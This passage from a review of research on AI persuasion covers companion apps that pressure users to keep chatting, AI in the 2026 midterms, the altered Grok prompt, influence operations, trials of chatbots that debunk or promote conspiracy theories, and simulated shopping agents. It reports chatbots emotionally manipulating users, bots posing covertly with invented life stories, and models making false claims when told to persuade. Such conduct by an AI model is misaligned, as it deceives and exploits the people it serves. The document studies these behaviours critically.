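The researchers audited six popular apps, collecting 200 farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying goodbye with a phrase such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. The paper's abstract gives 37% as the rate for all 1,200 farewells, but the rate is 31% when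 Flourish is included.

The audit collected real replies to fictitious users, so it can't show whether the pressure keeps anyone in the app. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,300 US adults. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. The participants then said goodbye and got one of six replies, chosen at random. After that they could leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes.

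| Jessie's reply | Share of pressuring replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
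| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |

All five kinds of pressure worked. The researchers describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, which is accurate but makes the effect sound larger than it was, because hardly anyone replies to a friendly goodbye. The promise of one more thing added about three messages and 82 seconds. The participants also hadn't chosen to leave. The researchers had told them that the required time was over and that they should say goodbye, so people who need to be somewhere else might react differently.

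The people who stayed were not enjoying themselves more. Those who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity, and some people wrote back in anger to the other replies. When Jessie claimed to exist only for them, one person answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many others were being polite. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. The researchers measured these feelings afterwards instead of varying them, so the evidence for why people stayed is weaker than the evidence that the replies kept them there. The findings are still a clear reason not to treat time in an app as a sign that people value it, as happens when a recommender is scored on minutes of use.

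The audit does not establish whether the companies intended any of this. De Freitas and colleagues think the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour, since they appeared after only four exchanges. However, the most effective tactic was one of the less common ones, and the apps most often used one of the least effective. A company that had carefully tuned its farewells to keep people chatting would probably have chosen differently. Some of the pleading may come from characters written to be clingy, many of them by other users, or from training models to win approval. Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid these tactics.

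### Would annoyed users discipline the companies?

In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. If people act on those feelings, the tactics should hurt the companies that use them.

A rough calculation suggests that a small rise in the share of users who leave each month would cancel the time gained from the best tactic. An extra 82 seconds is about 9% of a 15-minute session, but in two of the datasets that De Freitas and colleagues checked, people said goodbye in only about 12% of conversations. The tactic would therefore add about 1% to the total time people spend in the app. If the app loses 20% of its users every month, the average user stays for five months, and raising that loss to just 20.2% would cancel the gain. Heavier users say goodbye more often,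 but even if half of all conversations ended with a goodbye, a rise to 20.9% would be enough.

Yet five of the six apps use these tactics. One possible reason is that companies don't notice the users they lose. A company that compares two versions of its chatbot for a week will see the longer sessions but not the cancellations three months later, much as OpenAI noticed the thumbs-up ratings before it noticed the flattery. Another possible reason is that the tactics drive away fewer users than the experiment implies. The participants had talked with Jessie for 15 minutes and had no subscription to cancel. Someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year may resent its pleading messages and still come back, and the loneliest users may have the fewest alternatives.

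Coercive and needy replies also provoked the most backlash. Among people who kept writing after Jessie grabbed their arm, 33% reacted negatively, compared with 4% of those it promised one more thing. That promise also kept people longest. A company that listened to its angriest users would therefore drop the guilt and the grabbing but keep the promise, which would lose it few customers and hold the rest for longer.

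## Observation of elections: campaigns, influence operations and voting advice

American campaigns used far more generative AI in the November 2026 midterm elections than in the previous cycle. Observers can total campaign spending and, with help from the companies involved, estimate how many messages campaigns sent. AI's effect on votes is much harder to measure, because ballots are secret and no one can observe the same election without AI.

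### What the ad money bought

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites the journalism institute Poynter for a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, produced the underlying count. The table follows the group's running tally, using its release, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), and a later summary, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

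| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | over $137 million | 73% |
| Late October | – | at least $187 million | – |

These sums are estimates of what it cost to run the ads. An ad's full cost counts whether AI faked an opponent's speech or supplied a few seconds of background. A campaign might have spent as much to air an ad filmed with actors. The tally also misses ads whose AI use nobody spotted.

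The reported share of ads without a disclaimer is probably an underestimate too. The researchers found some of the AI ads by searching for disclaimers, so they were more likely to catch labelled ones. In September the unlabelled ads accounted for 78% of the spending, more than their share of the ads. Leaving out the label isn't always illegal, since only 30 states require one. But *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. The ad discloses in small text that Blakeman's campaign paid for it, but not that it uses AI, although New York law requires both. The state's Democrats have filed a complaint.

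Republicans and their allies ran between 80% and 90% of the AI ads, depending on when they were counted, and then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

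The headline of that article claims more than an election result can show. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they had annoyed voters. Democrats hoped for such a backlash. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that they avoided AI ads and cited the Republican ones as proof that the party can't be trusted. They had some reason to expect this to work. In a poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something he never said.

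The midterms are also a poor test of the laboratory findings because the ads used AI differently. In the experiments, the AI held a conversation and chose its arguments to suit the other person's replies. The midterm ads were one-way videos, in which AI was mostly used to produce footage without a film crew.

### Text messages that answer back

A few campaigns did use AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports on Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Campaigns give the chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging people. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

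Most of the available figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) come from the companies that sell these bots. By July, one of them, Convos, had signed up roughly 50 campaigns. Another, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, estimated that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Together, his estimates imply that 0.5–2% of the people texted have these longer exchanges, which is consistent with the firm's total. One campaign's chatbot had a lower reply rate, with only 1.7% of targeted voters responding, according to Tadepalli's account of the CBS report.

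None of these figures is a count of votes. As a rough illustration, if 1% of people texted have a real conversation and the bot changes the vote of one in ten of those, it would win over one person in every thousand texted, or 2,500 people if 2.5 million each got one text. One in ten is about the rate at which Canadians and Poles switched their stated vote in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It is probably too high for the United States, where few participants in the same research changed how they planned to vote.

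A campaign would have trouble detecting so small a gain by comparing people it texted with people it didn't. By the standard formula, it would need to learn how nearly 4 million people in each group voted. It would be much cheaper to text everyone, then randomly assign those who reply to get either persuasion or a few neutral questions. An effect of one in ten would usually show up with about 400 people in each group, and at a 1% conversation rate the campaign could find those 800 people by texting 80,000 voters. It would have to text more if some of them refused to say how they voted.

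### Voters who ask a chatbot

Campaigns have to buy the attention that voters give a chatbot when they ask it for advice. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports for NPR that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information. The survey figures behind this cover searches on every subject. About half of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. Most of those searches may have nothing to do with an election.

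Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises two tests that NPR drew on. In the first, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled someone into, for example, missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

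The accuracy of chatbots' answers to voting questions depended more on which chatbot a voter used than on what they asked. NPR found that Claude's answers were wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on it could have missed the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

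These mistakes look like errors rather than strategic deception, though a tester could check by asking the same question once as a Democrat and once as a Republican.

The second test, NPR's own, came closer to steering. Its reporters pushed five chatbots to recommend candidates, and four produced lists. Such a list may help a voter who has explained what she cares about and has nine judges to choose from but no time to read about them. The test shows that chatbots will make recommendations under pressure, but it didn't measure how often ordinary users press for a list or how many follow it when they vote. If the lists consistently favored one side, that bias would affect everyone who followed them, without any campaign having to find those people first.

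### Grok and South Africa

The company that runs a chatbot can introduce such a lean with a few lines of text, as happened, intentionally or not, with xAI's Grok on 14 May 2025. Users of the social network X who asked Grok about baseball salaries and other everyday subjects got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Some of the replies described the claim as disputed.

xAI's explanation, a day later, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. The change directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI added that this broke its rules and had bypassed its usual review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from altering them without review, but it didn't name the person responsible or give a motive. Outsiders therefore know the mechanism,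 on the company's word, and not the purpose.

Users caught this within hours because the instruction was clumsy. An instruction to mention South Africa only when someone asked about refugees or farming would have been far harder to spot. The episode is good evidence that one edit can put a political claim into many conversations at once. Nobody measured whether it changed any opinions, and the odd replies may mainly have made people distrust Grok.

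### Russian and Iranian operations

Foreign governments have also tried to use chatbots, though mostly as writing tools. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes two cases in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have drawn little attention.

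In both cases, the material that spread did so through people or publications, while the comments that AI could produce in bulk hardly spread. An official denial shows that a claim reached an official, but not that the public believed it, and a published article may have had very few readers.

Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from 2024, as evidence that such operations fail. None of the report's five cases scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Many of the operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Russian case suggests that this record is somewhat less reassuring now. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and those that pass for ordinary opinion are the hardest to catch.

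### If AI is so persuasive, where are the results?

Tadepalli argues from this evidence that persuasion in a study does not translate into persuasion in the world. Studies have found that AI out-persuades champion debaters, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. If it worked as well outside the laboratory, we should see the effects by now. He thinks we don't, because the ads failed, few people answered the texts, and the foreign operations got most of their engagement from their own accounts.

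He finds the polling evidence most compelling. The polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had been winning people over, he argues, there should have been a late swing toward the Republicans, who did most of the AI advertising, and the polls would have missed part of it.

This makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't exclude a modest one. If the ads gained Republicans half a point, the polls would have been off by four and a half points without them instead of four, and no analyst could tell the difference. The polls would also have picked up any persuasion that happened before the last interviews, so only persuasion in the final days could affect the polling error. An effect from the texting bots would be even harder to detect this way, since a gain of one voter in a thousand is a fortieth of the polling error.

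Slow adoption is another possible explanation, but it fits some uses of AI much better than others. Campaigns quickly adopted AI for ads and office work. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 83% of political consultants used it at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier, for tasks such as drafting scripts and fundraising emails. Convos had about 50 clients, which suggests that the kind of conversations that did so well in experiments were much rarer. So few voters talked to a persuasive chatbot that it is hard to conclude from the midterms that the chatbots failed. Tadepalli could answer that campaigns were slow to adopt them because early reply rates were poor, which may be true of some campaigns.

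Rival AI ads can't have cancelled each other out, because Democrats paid for so few. But the Democrats' attacks on the ads, or ordinary campaigning, might have offset any gain from them. In that case, AI did move voters, but the effect wouldn't show in the vote totals. Vote totals also wouldn't show a change in how divided the public is, which is the danger in Kunievsky's model.

Linch takes a more moderate view than Tadepalli. He places current AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, and he gives more weight to how little sign of it there is in the real world than to the experiments. But he also cites a case where AI scored higher in the field than in the lab. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/changemyview, the arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human replies. In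 the covert Zurich experiment on the forum itself, the same model reached about the 98th percentile, with the help of invented life stories. The experiment is also a reason to doubt Tadepalli's remark that he sees plenty of bots on social media but no sign that they persuade anyone, since no forum user said they suspected the bots in the experiment.

Tadepalli's conclusion does not distinguish how often persuasive conversations happen from how much each one persuades people, which the eight-week trial measured separately. The midterm records provide evidence almost entirely about how often they happen. The low rate of one conversation per hundred texts is enough to explain why nobody noticed the bots' influence, even if each conversation was as persuasive as those in the laboratory.

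## Trials of AI that corrects false beliefs and improves decisions

A chatbot that can change people's minds can also correct their mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly on conspiracy theories. These make good tests because most of the ones people name are false, so we can use the facts to judge whether a change of mind is an improvement, without having to decide whether to judge by a person's old tastes or new ones.

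### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A model condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of the belief by answering their evidence over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

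Belief fell more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In both, believers lost about a fifth of their confidence. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so most still leaned toward their theory but were less sure of it. The effect was only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world.

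Costello and colleagues questioned the first group again after 10 days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. The effect of political chatbots on voters shrank by more than half within a month. Perhaps a believer who has learned why a piece of evidence fails can recall the reason whenever the theory comes up, while a voter keeps hearing from both sides. This is a guess, because the two kinds of trial differed in many other ways.

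*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the rules for screening participants differed between the paper and its analysis code, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, went online in September 2026. It includes 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still describes a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The more exact figures given here come from the original paper and may change slightly.

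Later trials have found the effect again, although overlapping teams ran most of them. Velez and colleagues cite a review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg that puts the average at 0.45 SD across nine trials. That is well below the 1.15 and 0.79 SD of the two 2024 experiments, but the unit may explain part of the gap. Those experiments admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, which narrows the range of starting answers and makes any shift look larger in SDs. A 13-point shift is 0.87 SD when the SD is 15 points, but only 0.52 when it is 25. Comparing shifts in points is safer, and by that measure conspiracy believers moved about as far as people who discussed ordinary policies with the stronger political chatbots.

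The method has also worked on beliefs tied to prejudice. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried it on 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Belief fell substantially, and participants who had initially viewed Jews unfavourably came to see them more favourably.

### Why specific counter-evidence works

Psychologists had often assumed that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs and so resist evidence. The chatbot might have succeeded for a reason other than its evidence, such as its patience or apparent neutrality. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

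| Experiment | What participants got | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | A chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies of about half the length | 13.8 |
| 1 | The same conversation, presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | A warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| 1 | A chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
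| 2 | The standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | A single message answering their reasons | 11.8 |
| 2 | A conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the warning, for example, may have weakened the effect by a few points without being detected. The chatbot without facts also told more stories and talked more about the harm that conspiracy theories do, so lack of evidence was not its only difference from the standard chatbot.

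Deference to a machine doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their beliefs. People with little trust in AI still moved by nearly 11 points. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations reduced belief even when participants thought the AI was human.

To change a belief, facts seem to need to address the person's own reasons for holding it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared AI conversations to a fixed list of known facts in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each time, the conversation lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, while the list lowered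 it by about 1 point more. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, a single tailored message had roughly four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation, so a good answer to someone's reasons may matter more than a long exchange.

These new theories also made it possible to test a chatbot when evidence is scarce. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts than it had with older theories and more on urging caution about what was not yet known. The effect was about half the size of the one on older theories, as we would expect if the chatbot persuades people mainly through evidence. But the effect was not meaningfully larger for theories about Kirk's killing, even though more was known about it.

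Even if there had been a plot, a chatbot instructed to argue against one would presumably have urged the same caution. Lower confidence in a plot was still reasonable given how little evidence the public had that week. But reducing that confidence is a weaker success than correcting a belief that investigators have already shown to be false.

It is unclear whether such a conversation protects people against later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first trial, participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk trial, a preregistered test found no effect on beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church. Participants' general belief in conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower, a difference only just distinguishable from chance.

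Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs without relying on counter-evidence. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in a theory they believed, and they became less convinced of it.

### People who resisted

An average fall of 12 points can include people whose belief didn't change or who became more certain. For *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026), Wardle, Brown and Scales read the transcripts of the 2024 trial to see how participants resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in their theory.

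Wardle and colleagues worry that arguing with a chatbot could strengthen such people's beliefs. In the 2024 trial, the estimated effect was a reduction in belief in every subgroup the researchers examined, so widespread strengthening is unlikely. Some individuals may still have become more convinced, because a subgroup's average can fall even when some members' beliefs strengthen. Wardle and colleagues also object that most studies of this kind measure only short-term changes in attitude. The two-month follow-up partly answers this objection, but it measured what people said they believed and not, for instance, where they looked for news.

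### The same models arguing the other way

If chatbots persuade people mainly through facts, they might be better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. The models were allowed to lie in every row of the table except the third.

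| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
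| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o moved people about as far toward the theory as away from it, and Claude moved them somewhat further toward it than away. GPT-5.2 was the exception because it usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell. These participants began undecided, so the results don't measure how easily a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic.

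On some measures, debunking the theory had a larger effect than promoting it. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants in the last experiment also wrote mock social media posts. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. After a conversation with Claude or Grok promoting the theory, it rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they post publicly than about what they privately suspect.

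Users did not reliably rate the debunking chatbot more highly. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments as stronger and more informative when the chatbot promoted the theory. The ratings favoured the debunking chatbot when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the models followed instructions.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Requiring every claim to be true therefore doesn't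 guarantee a true conclusion.

Costello and colleagues then told the misled participants about the deception and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the researchers corrected their own deception immediately, and someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such correction.

### Advice on health and money

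Cass Sunstein hopes that AI "choice engines" will recommend options suited to each person's situation. Such advice is harder to evaluate than correcting a belief, because it improves a decision only if the person asks for the right help and then acts on it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right level of care.

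The transcripts showed failures by both users and models. Users left out important symptoms and didn't always take up a correct suggestion when the model made one. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but testing a model without users can't show whether they are.

Advice can also help some people and hurt others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. The mentor had no effect on average revenue and profit, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained from it, while those doing badly earned less than similar owners with the guide. Struggling owners asked the mentor for help about as often as successful ones, but they asked about harder problems.

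Results can be better on narrow tasks that have a right answer, as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed.

### Political views, where nobody has the answer key

A voter's opinion on tax reform can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers need another way to judge whether a chatbot improved it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issue in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers measure the participants' opinions before and afterwards.

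This standard is appealing because people can accept it without agreeing on the right policy. An opponent and a supporter of a carbon tax might both trust a process that lets citizens hear each side. The standard resembles that of informed judgement, except that real people do the judging, so nobody has to guess what an informed person would think.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or chat about travel instead. They did not instruct the models to persuade. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and how chatbots should behave. The researchers checked whether the proposals that gained support in the polls also gained support after the conversations.

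They tended to, for both the general political proposals and those about chatbots. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so discussing the issues caused it. All six models had similar effects, even though participants liked some much better than others.

However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations, whereas it narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a fellow citizen with opposing views is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

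Agreement with a deliberative poll is also limited evidence of good influence. Suppose citizens who deliberate become more favourable to ranked-choice voting. A chatbot could move its users the same way by explaining the system well or by inventing a study that supports it. The benchmark compares only where opinions end up, so it can't detect the process harm in the second case. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar shifts can have different causes and advise against training models to match the polls.

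The standard can also penalise a chatbot for being right, because the citizens in a poll learn from the organisers' briefing papers, and a chatbot might provide important information that the papers left out. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers excluded immigration. A chatbot's influence on views about how chatbots should behave needs particular care, because its maker has an interest in what people conclude. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model.

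AI can also help groups deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a model to act as a mediator. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted statements that all of them might accept, they criticised the one they preferred, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK public produced similar results.

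The AI mediator had to satisfy people who disagreed, which left it less room to flatter any one of them. But a statement that everyone can accept may be vague, and it may be wrong if the whole group shares a mistake. The human mediators were participants assigned to the role, so the comparison doesn't show that the model would outperform a professional mediator.

### Conditions for success

The debunking trials had an unusual advantage because, for most of the theories, anyone could check which side the evidence supported. Their chatbots also made mostly true claims. The reverse experiments show that both conditions matter, since the same kind of conversation moves people toward a false belief about as easily when the operator tells the chatbot to argue for one and allows it to lie.

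Participants had also agreed to discuss their beliefs. Willing people are harder to find outside a paid survey, and those who would benefit most from a correction may never start a conversation with the chatbot. Telling participants the chatbot's aim had no clear effect on the result, so a designer who wants to correct false beliefs has little to gain from hiding it.

Nobody stood to profit from what participants in these trials came to believe, and none of the trials tested what happens when someone does. A drug company could sponsor a chatbot that uses only true claims to correct a real misconception about its vaccine, for people who asked for the information. Those people would still have reason to want to know who paid for the chatbot, because the company would choose which misconceptions to correct and could ignore the ones that help its sales.

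## Simulated markets in which AI agents buy for people

An AI shopping agent searches, compares or buys on a person's behalf. It might protect its user from many sales tactics, since it can read every clause of a contract and doesn't need flattery or glossy pictures. Some agents already make purchases. OpenAI's Dots can buy things through accounts the user connects, and have been available on the $20-a-month plan since 2 December 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a TV its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's Muse can pay at online checkouts and asks its user before each purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

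Shopping tools can help the people who use them. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, cite a randomised experiment in an online marketplace, where a tool that showed shoppers the full price eliminated most of the overpayment caused by late-added fees. But an experiment on individual shoppers can't show how sellers will respond once many of their customers have such a tool, so researchers have turned to simulations. The simulated shoppers are language models or formulas, with needs and budgets that the researchers invented. The results can therefore show how a harm or benefit might arise, but not how large it would be in a real market.

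### Who pays for the savings?

In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, guests who pay hidden charges subsidise the rooms of guests who avoid them. If assistants help more people avoid the charges, sellers may raise their base prices to recover the money, and people without assistants would then pay both the higher prices and the hidden charges.

Suppose an assistant saves its user 10 on a purchase, and sellers respond by raising the base price by 4 for everyone. The user still gains 6, but a shopper without an assistant loses 4. If a share s of shoppers have assistants, the average gain per shopper is

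6 × s − 4 × (1 − s) = 10 × s − 4

| Share with an assistant | Average gain per shopper |
|---|---|
| 20% | −2 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |

In practice the price rise would probably depend on the share too. If the 10 is a fee that sellers no longer collect, and they recover all of it through the base price, that price must rise by 10 × s. Shoppers as a group are then no better off than before assistants existed, however many of them have one. At 50%, those with assistants gain 5 and the rest lose 5. Close to 100%, those with assistants gain almost nothing and the rest lose nearly 10. Everyone would still have good reason to get an assistant.

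Huang and Xiao tested this in a simulated car-rental market, with language models playing the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. Providing a car costs a company $80 a day, but the companies advertise it for about $70 and make up the difference with two charges. One is up to $15 for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter can avoid. The other is up to $12 for a pre-selected add-on, which an assistant can cancel online. Half the renters got an assistant. Each market was run in one version where the companies' prices and terms were fixed and another where the companies could change them.

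Across 30 markets, assistants saved their users an average of $13.70 a day when the companies could not respond and $8.70 when they could. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from preventing missed car bookings. Without an assistant, renters failed to book a car on about 15% of days and paid $120 for taxis. Higher rental prices only slightly reduced the saving from preventing missed bookings, but that saving may not exist outside the simulation, because real people may be better than a language model at remembering to book.

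Renters without assistants paid about $0.40 a day more, though the true effect could range from a saving of $0.60 to a cost of $1.30. Huang and Xiao had forecast a cost of $3.60 using a simpler model with fixed rules in place of the language models. The companies raised their daily rate by about $4.40, but they also cut their charges for everyone. They billed unassisted renters for the add-on in 30 fewer rentals per hundred, which at the maximum price of $12 would save these renters an average of $3.60 per rental.

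This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the simulated renters read the fine print far more often than real customers do. They opened it on 82.5% of days, while studies that track real shoppers find that at most 1% open a licence agreement. But the renters often failed to act on what they read, and cancelled the add-on in time in only 36% of rentals, compared with 97% when an assistant could do it for them. Across the seven versions of the market that Huang and Xiao compared, unassisted renters tended to do worse where hidden charges brought in more money. Because real customers seldom read the terms, they may well pay more in hidden charges than these renters did, and would then have more to lose.

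A company that wants to keep a hidden charge can also make cancelling harder. When renters had to cancel by phone, those with assistants did so in time in only 13% of cases. Few companies in the main simulation tried anything like this, but real ones might.

In six of the markets, Huang and Xiao had pricing software, rather than the language models, set the charges. The share of the time that companies charged no fees rose from 19% to 89%, and the assistants' average saving over the whole run fell from $10.40 to $5.10. An assistant can therefore save its user less because prices have become more honest, so a company that advertises its assistant's savings has little interest in honest prices.

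### Better choices and higher prices

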